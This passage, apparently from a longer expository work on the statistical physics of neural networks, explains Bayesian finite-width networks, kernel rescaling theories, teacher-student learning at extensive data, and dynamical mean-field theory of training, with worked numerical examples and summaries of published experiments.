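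mean kᵀ(K + 1/β)⁻¹y and variance k₀ − kᵀ(K + 1/β)⁻¹k.

The network's mean output equals the prediction of kernel ridge regression. For σ = erf, v = 1 and two inputs of length √D with normalised overlap ρ, the kernel is (2/π) arcsin(2ρ/3). After training on a single noise-free pattern with label 1, the network's output at an input with overlap ρ = 0.5 with that pattern has mean 0.47 and standard deviation 0.60.

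The labels still do not affect the kernel when the network has several wide hidden layers. Let T(C) be the kernel that one layer produces from the covariance C_μν = g^μ·g^ν/D of its summed inputs. A network with L wide hidden layers then has the kernel Tᴸ(C), which is T applied L times.

A finite network departs from this picture when P is comparable to N. For given first-layer weights, the outputs are still exactly Gaussian, because the output weights are. Their covariance is the empirical kernel, the average of v·σ(fᵢ·g^μ)σ(fᵢ·g^ν) over the N neurons. Suppose the first-layer weights multiply the whole kernel by a factor s. This change has a log prior probability of order −N and changes the log-likelihood of the labels by an amount of order P. The prior dominates and s stays at 1 when P is fixed, but the two terms compete when P is proportional to N, as entropy and energy do for the perceptron.

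### One hidden layer in the proportional limit

In *A statistical mechanics framework for Bayesian deep neural networks*, Pacelli, Ariosto and colleagues (2022) calculate the outcome of this competition. They keep the training set fixed instead of averaging over it, so they need no replicas.

The first step linearises the loss. The imaginary version of the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation gives each pattern a Gaussian variable t_μ of variance β and replaces its factor exp(−β(y^μ − h^μ)²/2) with an average of exp(i·t_μ(y^μ − h^μ)). Pacelli and colleagues introduce these variables through delta functions, which leads to the same integral. The exponent is now linear in the outputs, so it is a sum over neurons, and the integral over the weights splits into N equal factors. Integrating out one output weight gives

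exp(−A²/2), with A = √(v/N) Σ_μ t_μ σ(f·g^μ).

The second step needs the distribution of A over the random first-layer weights f. A is a sum over patterns, whereas the argument for infinite width used a sum over neurons. If A is Gaussian, its variance is tᵀKt/N, and the average of exp(−A²/2) is (1 + tᵀKt/N)^(−1/2). All N neurons together contribute

(1 + tᵀKt/N)^(−N/2).

This is the characteristic function of the untrained network's outputs. As N grows with tᵀKt fixed, it approaches exp(−tᵀKt/2), the characteristic function of the Gaussian process. For one pattern with t²K = 4, the finite-width expression is 1.4⁻⁵ ≈ 0.186 at N = 10 and 0.136 at N = 1,000, compared with e⁻² ≈ 0.135 for the Gaussian. With a single pattern, there is no sum to which a central limit theorem could apply, so the formula is exact only for linear neurons.

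Pacelli and colleagues connect this result to Student's t-distribution, which resembles a Gaussian with heavier tails. Strictly, the expression has the shape of a Student-t density in the variables t, not in the outputs. All P outputs share a random factor s, and once s is fixed they are Gaussian with covariance sK. The factor therefore plays the same role as an auxiliary field. N·s has a chi-squared distribution with N degrees of freedom (the distribution of a sum of N squared standard Gaussians). For one output of variance K, the randomness of s produces a fourth cumulant of 6K²/N.

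### A central limit theorem over patterns

The terms of A are not independent, because the same weights f act on every pattern. Péter Breuer and Péter Major proved a central limit theorem for such sums in 1983. Let the summed inputs be standard Gaussian variables with correlations C_μν, and let σ have mean zero and finite variance. Let R be the order of the lowest Hermite polynomial that σ contains, called its Hermite rank. The sum of σ over the patterns, divided by √P, tends to a Gaussian if

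Σ_ν |C_μν|ᴿ stays below a fixed bound for every μ as P grows.

A high rank helps because weak correlations become much weaker when raised to the power R. Each term in A also has its own coefficient t_μ. Jean-Marc Bardet and Donatas Surgailis extended the theorem to unequal coefficients, under further regularity conditions. The theorem fails for some choices of t, such as those that give one pattern nearly all the weight. Pacelli and colleagues assume that such choices contribute negligibly to the integral.

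For inputs with independent Gaussian entries, two patterns have a correlation of about 1/√D, so the sum in the condition is of order P/D^(R/2). P can therefore grow in proportion to D if the nonlinearity has rank 2. But erf and ReLU have rank 1, for which the theorem guarantees the result only if P grows no faster than √D. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so √D is 28. For 1,000 random patterns of that size, the sum is about 30 for rank 1 and 2.3 for rank 2. Real images resemble one another, so many of their correlations do not shrink with D.

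The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Linear neurons have rank 1, yet the formula holds for them at any P, N and D, because a sum of jointly Gaussian variables is Gaussian however strongly they are correlated. Pacelli and colleagues also derive their result without the theorem for σ(u) = u + u², which also has rank 1. They conclude that the restriction to √D patterns is too pessimistic and conjecture that their one-layer theory is exact in the proportional limit, but the evidence for erf networks trained on images is experimental.

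### Training rescales the kernel

Pacelli and colleagues fix the variance of A with a delta function, so two order parameters remain: this variance and its conjugate variable. At the saddle point, the conjugate variable equals 1/(1 + variance), and it is the scale factor s. Eliminating the variance leaves a function of s alone. Without label noise, s minimises

s − ln s + α ln s + αr/s, with r = yᵀK⁻¹y/P.

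The first two terms come from the prior and the last two from the data. Setting the derivative to zero gives

s = ½[1 − α + √((1 − α)² + 4αr)].

The number r compares the labels with labels drawn from the infinitely wide network's Gaussian process, for which r averages exactly 1. If r is less than 1, the labels vary less than expected under that process, and training shrinks the kernel.

| α = P/N | s for r = 0.25 | s for r = 1 | s for r = 4 |
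|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1 | 1.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1 | 1.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1 | 2.61 |

The Gaussian-process formulas predict a new output once K, k and k₀ are each multiplied by s. Without label noise, s cancels from the mean and multiplies the variance, so training the first layer changes only how much predictions vary between posterior samples. The finite network therefore makes the same average prediction as the infinitely wide one, and its expected squared error is lower exactly when r < 1.

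This still affects classification. Suppose the output on an image of class +1 has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so 84% of sampled networks classify the image correctly. With s = 0.5, the standard deviation drops to 0.35 and the share classifying it correctly rises to 92%.

### Tests on images

Pacelli and colleagues tested the theory on two tasks with labels of 0 and 1: telling handwritten 0s from 1s in MNIST, and cars from planes in CIFAR-10. They trained erf networks of various widths with Langevin dynamics (gradient descent plus noise), which samples from the posterior. The measured test losses followed the predicted curves, falling with width when r was above 1 and rising when r was below 1. The theory also predicts that a smaller prior variance v for the output weights reduces the test error at every width, and their experiments confirmed this.

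*Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison at several temperatures, with close attention to sampling errors. With 1,000 patterns, finite width lowered the test loss on MNIST and raised it on CIFAR-10. The theory matched both results except in the narrowest networks, where one expects a large-N formula to fail. It also correctly predicted that the CIFAR-10 curves for two temperatures cross as the width changes, so fitting the training labels as closely as possible is not always best.

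These are good tests of the predicted error, but they cover two-class tasks and networks that can fit their training labels. Pacelli and colleagues do not expect the theory to hold when P is much larger than N.

### Deeper networks and the Wishart ansatz

In a deep network, the random empirical kernel of one layer determines the distribution of the next. Pacelli and colleagues extended their calculation to deep networks by treating the sums in each layer as Gaussian and neglecting correlations between neurons of the same layer. In *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks*, Baglioni, Keup and colleagues (2026) approximate the kernels instead.

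They start from deep linear networks, where the distribution is known exactly. Given the layer below, the summed inputs of the N neurons are independent Gaussian vectors with P entries each, and the empirical kernel is their sample covariance matrix. Such a matrix has a Wishart distribution. If its mean is M, then for any fixed vector t,

tᵀ(empirical kernel)t = s·tᵀMt,

where N·s is chi-squared with N degrees of freedom. Nonlinear layers do not have exactly this distribution. The equivalent Wishart ansatz assumes that each layer's fluctuations have the same effect on the final kernel as if they did.

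One can then remove the layers one by one, starting from the output. Each contributes an independent factor s_ℓ, and the random kernel of the last layer behaves like

s₁s₂⋯s_L·Tᴸ(C).

A network with L hidden layers has L order parameters, and its predictions depend only on their product. If all layers have width N and there is no label noise, the order parameters are equal at the saddle point. At α = 1 their product is r^(L/(L+1)), where r now contains the deep network's kernel. For r = 0.25, the product is 0.50 with one hidden layer, 0.35 with three and 0.28 with ten. A deeper network can change the scale of its kernel more easily because each layer makes part of the change.

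A Gaussian approximation for the factors s_ℓ would be too inaccurate. At N = 200, each factor has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 before training. If training halves a factor, its new value is five standard deviations below the mean, where the Gaussian exponent overestimates the chi-squared probability by a factor of about 900. Baglioni and colleagues therefore use the theory of large deviations, which gives the exponential rate at which such rare values become unlikely. They measured these rates in untrained networks with a method that samples rare values more often. The measured rates were far from Gaussian and close to the prediction for erf networks, with larger discrepancies for ReLU.

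They then sampled trained networks with 200 neurons per layer and up to about ten hidden layers. They measured fit with an R² that is 0 when the ansatz does no better than the infinite-width theory and 1 when its prediction is perfect.

| Task and neurons | R² for training loss | R² for test error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, erf | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, erf | 0.982 | 0.955 |
| Random Gaussian inputs, ReLU | 0.992 | 0.914 |

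An R² of 0.999 means that the ansatz's relative errors are typically about 3% as large as those of the infinite-width theory, and an R² of 0.914 means they are about 29% as large. A high R² can therefore reflect a poor infinite-width prediction as well as a good ansatz.

The ansatz becomes less accurate when depth and data are both large. On random Gaussian inputs at α = 2.5, deviations grew gradually with depth beyond three hidden layers. The failure was more surprising in ReLU networks with six or more hidden layers on CIFAR-10, at the same α and low temperature. The training and test losses first settled near the predicted values, in some runs for millions of updates, and then suddenly dropped. Four samplers gave the same result, and the drop became sharper as N and P grew together. No known mechanism explains it. A sampling experiment stopped before the drop could appear to confirm the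 theory.

Finite width does not always help a deep network. Pacelli and colleagues trained ReLU networks on 100 patterns at α = 0.1 and found an improvement over infinite width only on MNIST with fewer than three hidden layers. With their prior, the entries of the infinite-width kernel shrink towards zero as depth increases, which eventually makes r larger than 1. Baglioni and colleagues choose a prior that prevents this shrinkage.

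In some other architectures, the scale factor becomes a matrix. In a network with several outputs, this matrix can also mix the outputs. In a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, it can give some image regions and their combinations more influence than others. Finite width then changes the average prediction for individual images. Baglioni and colleagues observed these changes on pictures of clothing, and the ansatz predicted many of them.

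### Adapting the whole kernel

Baglioni and colleagues show that the hidden layers of a fully connected network with one output can learn about the classes, even though a single number rescales the network's kernel. They trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers of 4,000 neurons on 1,000 images of cars and planes, and divided its output by an additional factor of √N, which forces the hidden layers to change more to fit the labels. After training, the empirical kernel of the last layer had clear blocks, with images of the same class more similar to one another than to the rest. The rescaled infinite-width kernel had no such blocks, but it predicted the test error well. The product of the scale factors was about 240, or nearly 4 per layer.

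The empirical kernel describes the features inside the trained network, while the rescaled kernel describes the distribution of its outputs. In deep linear networks the two descriptions are equivalent, because rescaling the output kernel corresponds to adding a term proportional to yyᵀ to the empirical kernels, and this term creates the blocks.

More detailed, adaptive theories treat every entry of the kernel as an order parameter. Helias and colleagues call rescaling and full adaptation the two favoured views of feature learning in Bayesian networks, and their notes derive the connection between them. The adaptive theories predict how the features in each layer change, including changes that a single factor cannot represent, but they require solving coupled equations for P × P matrices. With 1,000 patterns, each symmetric matrix has 500,500 distinct entries, whereas the rescaling theory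 has one scale factor per layer. In the proportional limit the number of unknowns grows like N², so the usual saddle-point argument does not apply. The argument is better justified if P stays fixed and the output has the additional factor 1/√N. The empirical kernels then take definite values that depend on the labels, even at infinite width.

Baglioni and colleagues recommend the rescaling theory as a baseline. A detailed theory should beat both this baseline and the infinite-width prediction, because it may beat the infinite-width prediction by capturing only the change of scale.

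### As many patterns as weights

So far P has grown only in proportion to N. In *Statistical physics of deep learning*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) let P grow in proportion to the number of weights, so P grows like D² while N is proportional to D. A teacher network with random weights supplies noisy labels, and the student has the same architecture and samples from the correct posterior. Averaging the student's output over the posterior gives the lowest mean squared error of any method. Excluding label noise, a single draw from the posterior has twice the error of this average. The output weights can be treated as known because there are only N of them, compared with ND weights in the hidden layer.

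The calculation assumes that the teacher's and students' outputs on a new input are jointly Gaussian. This is plausible because the teacher's output is spread over many neurons and directions. Barbier and colleagues tested this assumption for a ReLU network with D = 300 and N = 150. The average of exp(ah₀ + bh₁), where h₀ and h₁ are the teacher's and a student's outputs, differed from the Gaussian prediction by 1.5% on average for a and b between 0 and 1.

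This assumption differs from the Gaussian equivalence for random features because the covariance retains the nonlinear parts of the network. Suppose σ has mean zero and Hermite coefficients c_k. For two students a and b, the covariance of the outputs is

Σ_k c_k²·(1/N) Σ_ij wᵢwⱼ ρ_ijᵏ, with ρ_ij = fᵢᵃ·fⱼᵇ.

The terms behave differently for different k:

- For k = 1, only D numbers are unknown, so the student learns the linear part perfectly.
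- For k = 2, the overlaps of unrelated neurons are about 1/√D, but their squares add up to a finite amount. They need an order parameter R₂ that compares the quadratic parts of two students.
- For k ≥ 3, unrelated neurons contribute at most about N/D^(3/2), which vanishes. What remains is the overlap q(w) between corresponding neurons, which can depend on their output weight w.

If the output weights have mean 0 and mean square 1, the test error of the averaged prediction, not counting the label noise, is

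c₂²(1 − R₂) + Σ_{k≥3} c_k²(1 − E[w²q(w)ᵏ]).

For ReLU with its mean subtracted, the quadratic part accounts for 23% of the output variance and the higher terms for 3%. For erf, the quadratic part is zero and the higher terms account for 9%.

### An integral over rotations

The recipe still needs the entropy of the order parameters. For q(w) this is a standard calculation, since fixing an overlap imposes a quadratic condition on the weights. R₂ is harder. It is the overlap of the matrices

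S = (1/√N) Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢfᵢᵀ

of two replicas. Fixing it imposes a condition of fourth order, and the integral no longer separates into one integral per weight.

Barbier and colleagues therefore integrate over the matrices S directly. They replace the complicated distribution of S at given q(w) with a simpler one of Wishart type, adjusted to give the correct average overlap between two replicas. A Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation decouples the replicas, and the result is equivalent to estimating S from the noisy observation √x·S + noise. In this auxiliary problem the directions of the eigenvectors of S are completely random, so the calculation requires an average over all rotations O,

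∫ dO exp[(D/2) Tr(OAOᵀB)],

for two D × D matrices A and B. This is the Harish-Chandra–Itzykson–Zuber integral. Its limit is usually intractable, but here the smallest possible estimation error has an explicit formula,

(1/x)[1 − (4π²/3) ∫ρ(s)³ ds],

where ρ is the density of the eigenvalues of the noisy matrix. As a check, if S were a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries with the same variance as the noise, the formula would give 1/(1 + x), the familiar result for estimating a single Gaussian number. The final equations combine this matrix problem with ordinary one-variable problems for the neuron overlaps.

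### When individual neurons emerge

With few patterns per weight, all the overlaps q(w) are zero. The student learns the linear part and a growing share of the quadratic part without identifying any of the teacher's neurons. In this phase, the error is the same for Gaussian weights and for weights of ±1. If σ is odd, it has no quadratic part, so the error stays constant. For erf neurons, the error would stay at 9% of the output variance.

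Above a critical value of P/D², student neurons begin to align with individual teacher neurons. Neurons with large output weights align first, because they affect the labels most. If all output weights are equal, the neurons all align at the same value of P/D². If the output weights have two different magnitudes, two transitions can occur, and Gaussian output weights produce a continuous sequence of transitions.

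Barbier and colleagues tested these predictions on networks with D = 200 and N = 100. They sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses gradients to make long moves, and started each run at the teacher's weights. The test errors and overlaps followed the theory. In a related test with D = 150 and N = 75, the optimally trained network had a lower error than a random-features model, whose hidden layer is fixed, even though that model had about 34,000 features, roughly three times the network's number of weights.

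Starting at the teacher's weights shows that a good solution exists, but not that training can find it. When training started from random weights, the error quickly fell to the value predicted for a student that has identified none of the teacher's neurons, and stayed there. When the output weights took only a few discrete values, the time needed to get below this error grew exponentially with D. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, had the same difficulty. With Gaussian output weights, the tests did not settle whether learning becomes hard in large networks. An algorithm may therefore fail to find the teacher's neurons even above the transition, where the data identify them.

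Barbier and colleagues extend the theory to two hidden layers if σ has no quadratic part, and to three or more if it has neither a linear nor a quadratic part. Teachers with more layers are harder to learn. With two hidden layers, the first can begin to align before the second, and the student can learn the product of the two weight matrices before it learns either one.

### The unproved steps

The calculation assumes that the outputs are jointly Gaussian, that each student neuron aligns with at most one teacher neuron, and that the higher powers of the overlaps between unrelated neurons are negligible. The assumption of replica symmetry is better justified, because the student's prior and architecture match the teacher's. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that their formula is exact for one hidden layer and a σ without a quadratic part, and they give a partial proof for a special case.

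Barbier and colleagues are less confident when σ has a quadratic part, because replacing the distribution of S may be only an approximation. The theory can be tested against a rigorous result for σ(u) = u² and Gaussian weights. If all output weights are equal, rotating the teacher's neurons among themselves leaves its output unchanged, so the student cannot identify them individually, however much data it has. But in the numerical solution of the replica equations, the student seems to identify them when N is smaller than about D. The free energies of the two solutions differ by at most about 1%, and the integrals are hard to evaluate accurately, so Barbier and colleagues cannot tell whether the theory or the numerical solution is wrong.

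## Can the same steps describe training over time?

The Gibbs distribution does not describe how long training takes or what the network learns first. Dynamical mean-field theory describes training over time by applying the same steps to whole trajectories, with the update rule in place of the loss function. Physicists developed it for spin glasses and extended it to random neural networks in the 1980s.

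### A random recurrent network

A small example contains all the steps. In a recurrent network, N neurons receive one another's outputs. Let the state evolve by

x(t + 1) = Jx(t),

where the couplings J_jl are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance g²/N. They stay the same at every step. The starting state x(0) is independent of them, and its entries have mean 0 and variance 1.

First, write the update rule as a constraint. For neuron j at time t, this is a delta function of x_j(t + 1) − Σ_l J_jl x_l(t). As with the Curie-Weiss magnet, the delta function is an integral of exponentials over a conjugate variable k_j(t), but now there is one such variable for every neuron and every time step. The exponent is linear in the couplings, so averaging over them is easy. For neuron j it gives

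exp{−½ Σ_ts k_j(t) g²C(t,s) k_j(s)}, with C(t,s) = (1/N) Σ_l x_l(t)x_l(s).

The order parameter C(t,s) is the overlap of the network's states at two times. The exponent is quadratic and couples the conjugate variables at different times. The imaginary version of the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation makes it linear by introducing a Gaussian noise η_j(t) with covariance g²C(t,s). Integrating over the conjugate variables then restores the delta functions, with a simpler constraint:

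x_j(t + 1) = η_j(t).

The neurons no longer interact. Each follows its own random process, driven by noise that stands for the input from all the others. The covariance of the noise is still unknown, but all neurons now follow the same kind of process, so C(t,s) must equal the average of x(t)x(s) over that process. This condition gives

C(t + 1, s + 1) = g²C(t,s).

Setting s = t shows that each step multiplies the variance of the activity by g². After ten steps, the variance is g²⁰ times its starting value, or about 0.12 times for g = 0.9 and 6.7 times for g = 1.1. States at different times are uncorrelated, so the activity evolves as if the couplings were redrawn at every step, although they stay the same. Helias and colleagues obtain the corresponding rule for deep networks with independent weights in each layer, where every linear layer multiplies the variance by a constant.

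*Path Integral Approach to Random Neural Networks* (Crisanti and Sompolinsky, 2018) treats a nonlinear network in continuous time. A neuron with internal state h outputs tanh(gh), so the covariance of the noise is the average of tanh(gh(t))·tanh(gh(s)). Below g = 1, the activity dies out, as in the linear network. Above it, the tanh stops the growth and the activity fluctuates chaotically. According to *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019), Sompolinsky and coworkers first calculated this transition in earlier work.

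### Why there are no replicas

The couplings and starting state determine exactly one trajectory, so the delta functions integrate to 1 whatever the couplings are. One can therefore average the path probabilities over the couplings directly. The Gibbs distribution, by contrast, has a normalising constant that varies with the couplings, so one has to average its logarithm. Cirano De Dominicis used direct averaging in 1978 to replace replicas in the theory of disordered systems.

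It also settles one of the saddle-point equations. Crisanti and Sompolinsky show that the consistent value for C's conjugate variable is zero. With any other value, the path probabilities need not add up to 1.

### Signals that return

In the example, J_jl and J_lj were independent. If they are equal, neuron j affects neuron l and part of the effect comes back through the same coupling. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2026), in *Disordered Dynamics in High Dimensions*, derive the equation for a symmetric network in continuous time. Its discrete version is

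x(t + 1) = η(t) + g² Σ_{s<t} R(t,s)x(s).

The response function R(t,s) is the average change in a neuron's state at time t per unit of extra input to that neuron in the update from s to s + 1. It makes the process depend on its own past.

After two steps, x(2) = η(1) + g²x(0). The noise has variance g⁴ and the returned signal adds another g⁴, so the total is twice that of the network with independent couplings. After ten steps, the ratio is 16,796. At g = 0.9, the variance grows about 2,000-fold, whereas independent couplings would reduce it to 0.12. This is consistent with the eigenvalues, which reach 2g in size for a symmetric J but only g for independent couplings.

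Training always involves returned signals. Gradient descent uses the same patterns to compute the errors and to turn these errors into weight changes.

### Regression during training

Bordelon and Pehlevan work this out for linear regression with α = P/N fixed and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. Let h(t) be the error in one weight, teacher minus student, and e(t) the error on one training pattern. A typical weight and a typical pattern then obey

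dh/dt = u(t) − ∫₀ᵗ R_e(t,s)h(s)ds,

e(t) = v(t) − (1/α)∫₀ᵗ R_h(t,s)e(s)ds + label noise.

The Gaussian noises u and v have covariances C_e(t,s)/α and C_h(t,s), respectively, so the errors on the patterns supply the noise for the weights and vice versa. C_e(t,t) is the training error and C_h(t,t) is the excess test error. The Fourier transform of R_h reproduces the Marchenko-Pastur law.

These equations also describe the effect of stopping early, which the static theory leaves out. At α = 1 with label noise of variance 0.1, ridgeless regression has an infinite excess error. Time is scaled so that, without label noise, the weight error along a direction of sample variance 1 would decay like e⁻ᵗ. Training from zero weights lowers the excess error from 1 to about 0.28 near t = 6. The error then climbs to 0.65 at t = 100 and keeps growing like √t. Stopping at the right moment is almost as good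 as using the best ridge penalty, which gives 0.27.

### Wide networks that learn features

Bordelon and Pehlevan study networks with hidden layers in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022). They keep the patterns fixed and average over the random initial weights. They scale the output by 1/(γN) and let the width N go to infinity, so the hidden layers can change by a finite amount. The parameter γ sets the strength of feature learning. As γ goes to zero, the kernel stays at its initial value.

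At any point in training, a weight matrix equals its random initial value plus all the updates so far. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes the gradient, sends signals backwards through the transpose of the same matrix. The calculation therefore needs constraints for both the forward and backward signals, and the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation produces two Gaussian noises, u and r.

For a neuron in a hidden layer, let h_μ(t) be its summed input on pattern μ and z_μ(t) the signal that returns to it from the layer above. Let b_μ = σ′(h_μ)z_μ, and let e_ν be the label minus the output on pattern ν. The equations are

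h_μ(t) = u_μ(t) + γ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ_ν [A⁻_μν(t,s) + e_ν(s)Φ⁻_μν(t,s)] b_ν(s),

z_μ(t) = r_μ(t) + γ ∫₀ᵗ ds Σ_ν [B⁺_μν(t,s) + e_ν(s)G⁺_μν(t,s)] σ(h_ν(s)).

A minus sign marks the layer below and a plus sign the layer above. The order parameters of each layer are averages over its neurons:

Φ_μν(t,s) = E[σ(h_μ(t))σ(h_ν(s))], G_μν(t,s) = E[b_μ(t)b_ν(s)],

A_μν(t,s) = (1/γ)E[∂σ(h_μ(t))/∂r_ν(s)], B_μν(t,s) = (1/γ)E[∂b_μ(t)/∂u_ν(s)].

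The noise u has covariance Φ⁻ and r has covariance G⁺, which closes the system of equations. In the first equation, the terms with e_νΦ⁻ add up the weight changes caused by past errors. The response function A⁻ appears because the layer below has learned from signals that came back through the same initial weights.

For squared loss, the errors then follow

de_μ/dt = −Σ_ν K_μν(t)e_ν(t).

K is a sum over the layers of weights, where each layer contributes the product of Φ just below it and G just above it at equal times. This is the kernel of the neural tangent features, except that it now changes during training.

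With a single hidden layer, A⁻ and B⁺ vanish and u and r do not vary in time. If its neurons are also linear, the patterns are at right angles with normalised length, and the labels form a vector of length 1, one equation for the length e of the error vector remains:

de/dt = −2e√(1 + γ²(1 − e)²).

When γ is close to zero, the error takes 2.3 units of time to fall to 1% of its initial value. At γ = 3 it takes about 0.97 units, because the hidden layer's kernel grows to about 3.2 times its starting size in the direction of the labels.

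Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the full equations with tanh networks with three hidden layers, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. At 2,500 neurons per layer, the theory matched the training loss, the kernels throughout training, and the distribution of the neurons' summed inputs before and after training. When they varied the width, the predicted and measured kernels agreed nearly perfectly from about 500 neurons per layer. This is good evidence that the equations describe how a wide network fits its training set, but a test with ten training images gives little evidence about generalisation.

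The noise in these equations is Gaussian, but the feedback terms generally make the summed inputs of a trained network non-Gaussian. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) observed this, as the theory predicted, in a ReLU network with 2,000 hidden neurons after ordinary gradient descent. Their paper, *The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks*, also extends the equations to several alternatives to gradient descent.

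### The price of two times and two patterns

The perceptron calculations ended with a few numbers, but here every order parameter is a function of two times and two patterns. With P patterns and T time steps, each kernel has P²T² entries, which is a million for 10 patterns and 100 steps, and 10¹² for 1,000 patterns and 1,000 steps. The computing time grows like P³T³. According to Bordelon and Pehlevan, solving the equations takes less time and memory than training a real network only if the network's width is much larger than PT.

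They solve the equations by guessing the kernels, drawing samples of the noise, computing the trajectories of many sample neurons, re-estimating the kernels from those trajectories, and repeating until the kernels converge. With three hidden layers this usually takes about 15 rounds. Setting A and B to zero simplifies the calculation by treating the forward and backward weights as independent. This approximation works early in training or at small γ, but in deep linear networks with strong feature learning it underestimates how much the kernels change.

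The derivation assumes that P and T stay fixed as N grows, and it is not fully rigorous. However, at γ = 1 its equations agree with those Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived earlier by a different method. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) uses the same approach to describe how networks train on one image task and then on another.

Averaging over random patterns as well can make the equations take much less computation to solve. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a discrete-time version whose complexity does not grow with the number of patterns or the input dimension. It can be solved one step at a time, since the kernels up to each step determine those at the next. However, *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) considers a hidden layer whose width grows with the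 input dimension, and its authors believe that no finite set of such quantities can then capture the mean squared error.

### Fluctuations around the limit

A network of finite width departs slightly from the limiting equations. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2019), in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks*, prove a central limit theorem for these departures. Their network has one hidden layer and an output that averages over its N neurons. Stochastic gradient descent trains it on one randomly drawn pattern at a time, for a number of steps proportional to N. As N grows, the distribution of the neurons' weights approaches a deterministic limit. The theorem states that √N times the remaining deviation tends to a Gaussian process, so the output on a given input is approximately

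limiting value + Gaussian fluctuation/√N.

A network with 10,000 neurons therefore fluctuates about a tenth as much as one with 100.

In dynamical mean-field theory, the central limit theorem applies to the input of a single neuron, and the resulting noise does not shrink as the network grows, whereas the fluctuations that Sirignano and Spiliopoulos study are in averages over the whole layer and vanish as the network grows. These fluctuations come from the random initial weights and the random choice of patterns. A deviation early in training also changes the later errors, and a linear equation describes how the deviation evolves.

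The proof assumes a fixed input dimension, a smooth σ with bounded derivatives, and bounded patterns and initial weights. This excludes ReLU neurons and Gaussian initial weights. For deeper networks, Bordelon and Pehlevan approximate the fluctuations by expanding the exponent around its saddle point, which again gives deviations of order 1/√N. In their tanh networks, Φ fluctuated most in the later layers and G in the early ones, because variance builds up in the direction each signal travels.
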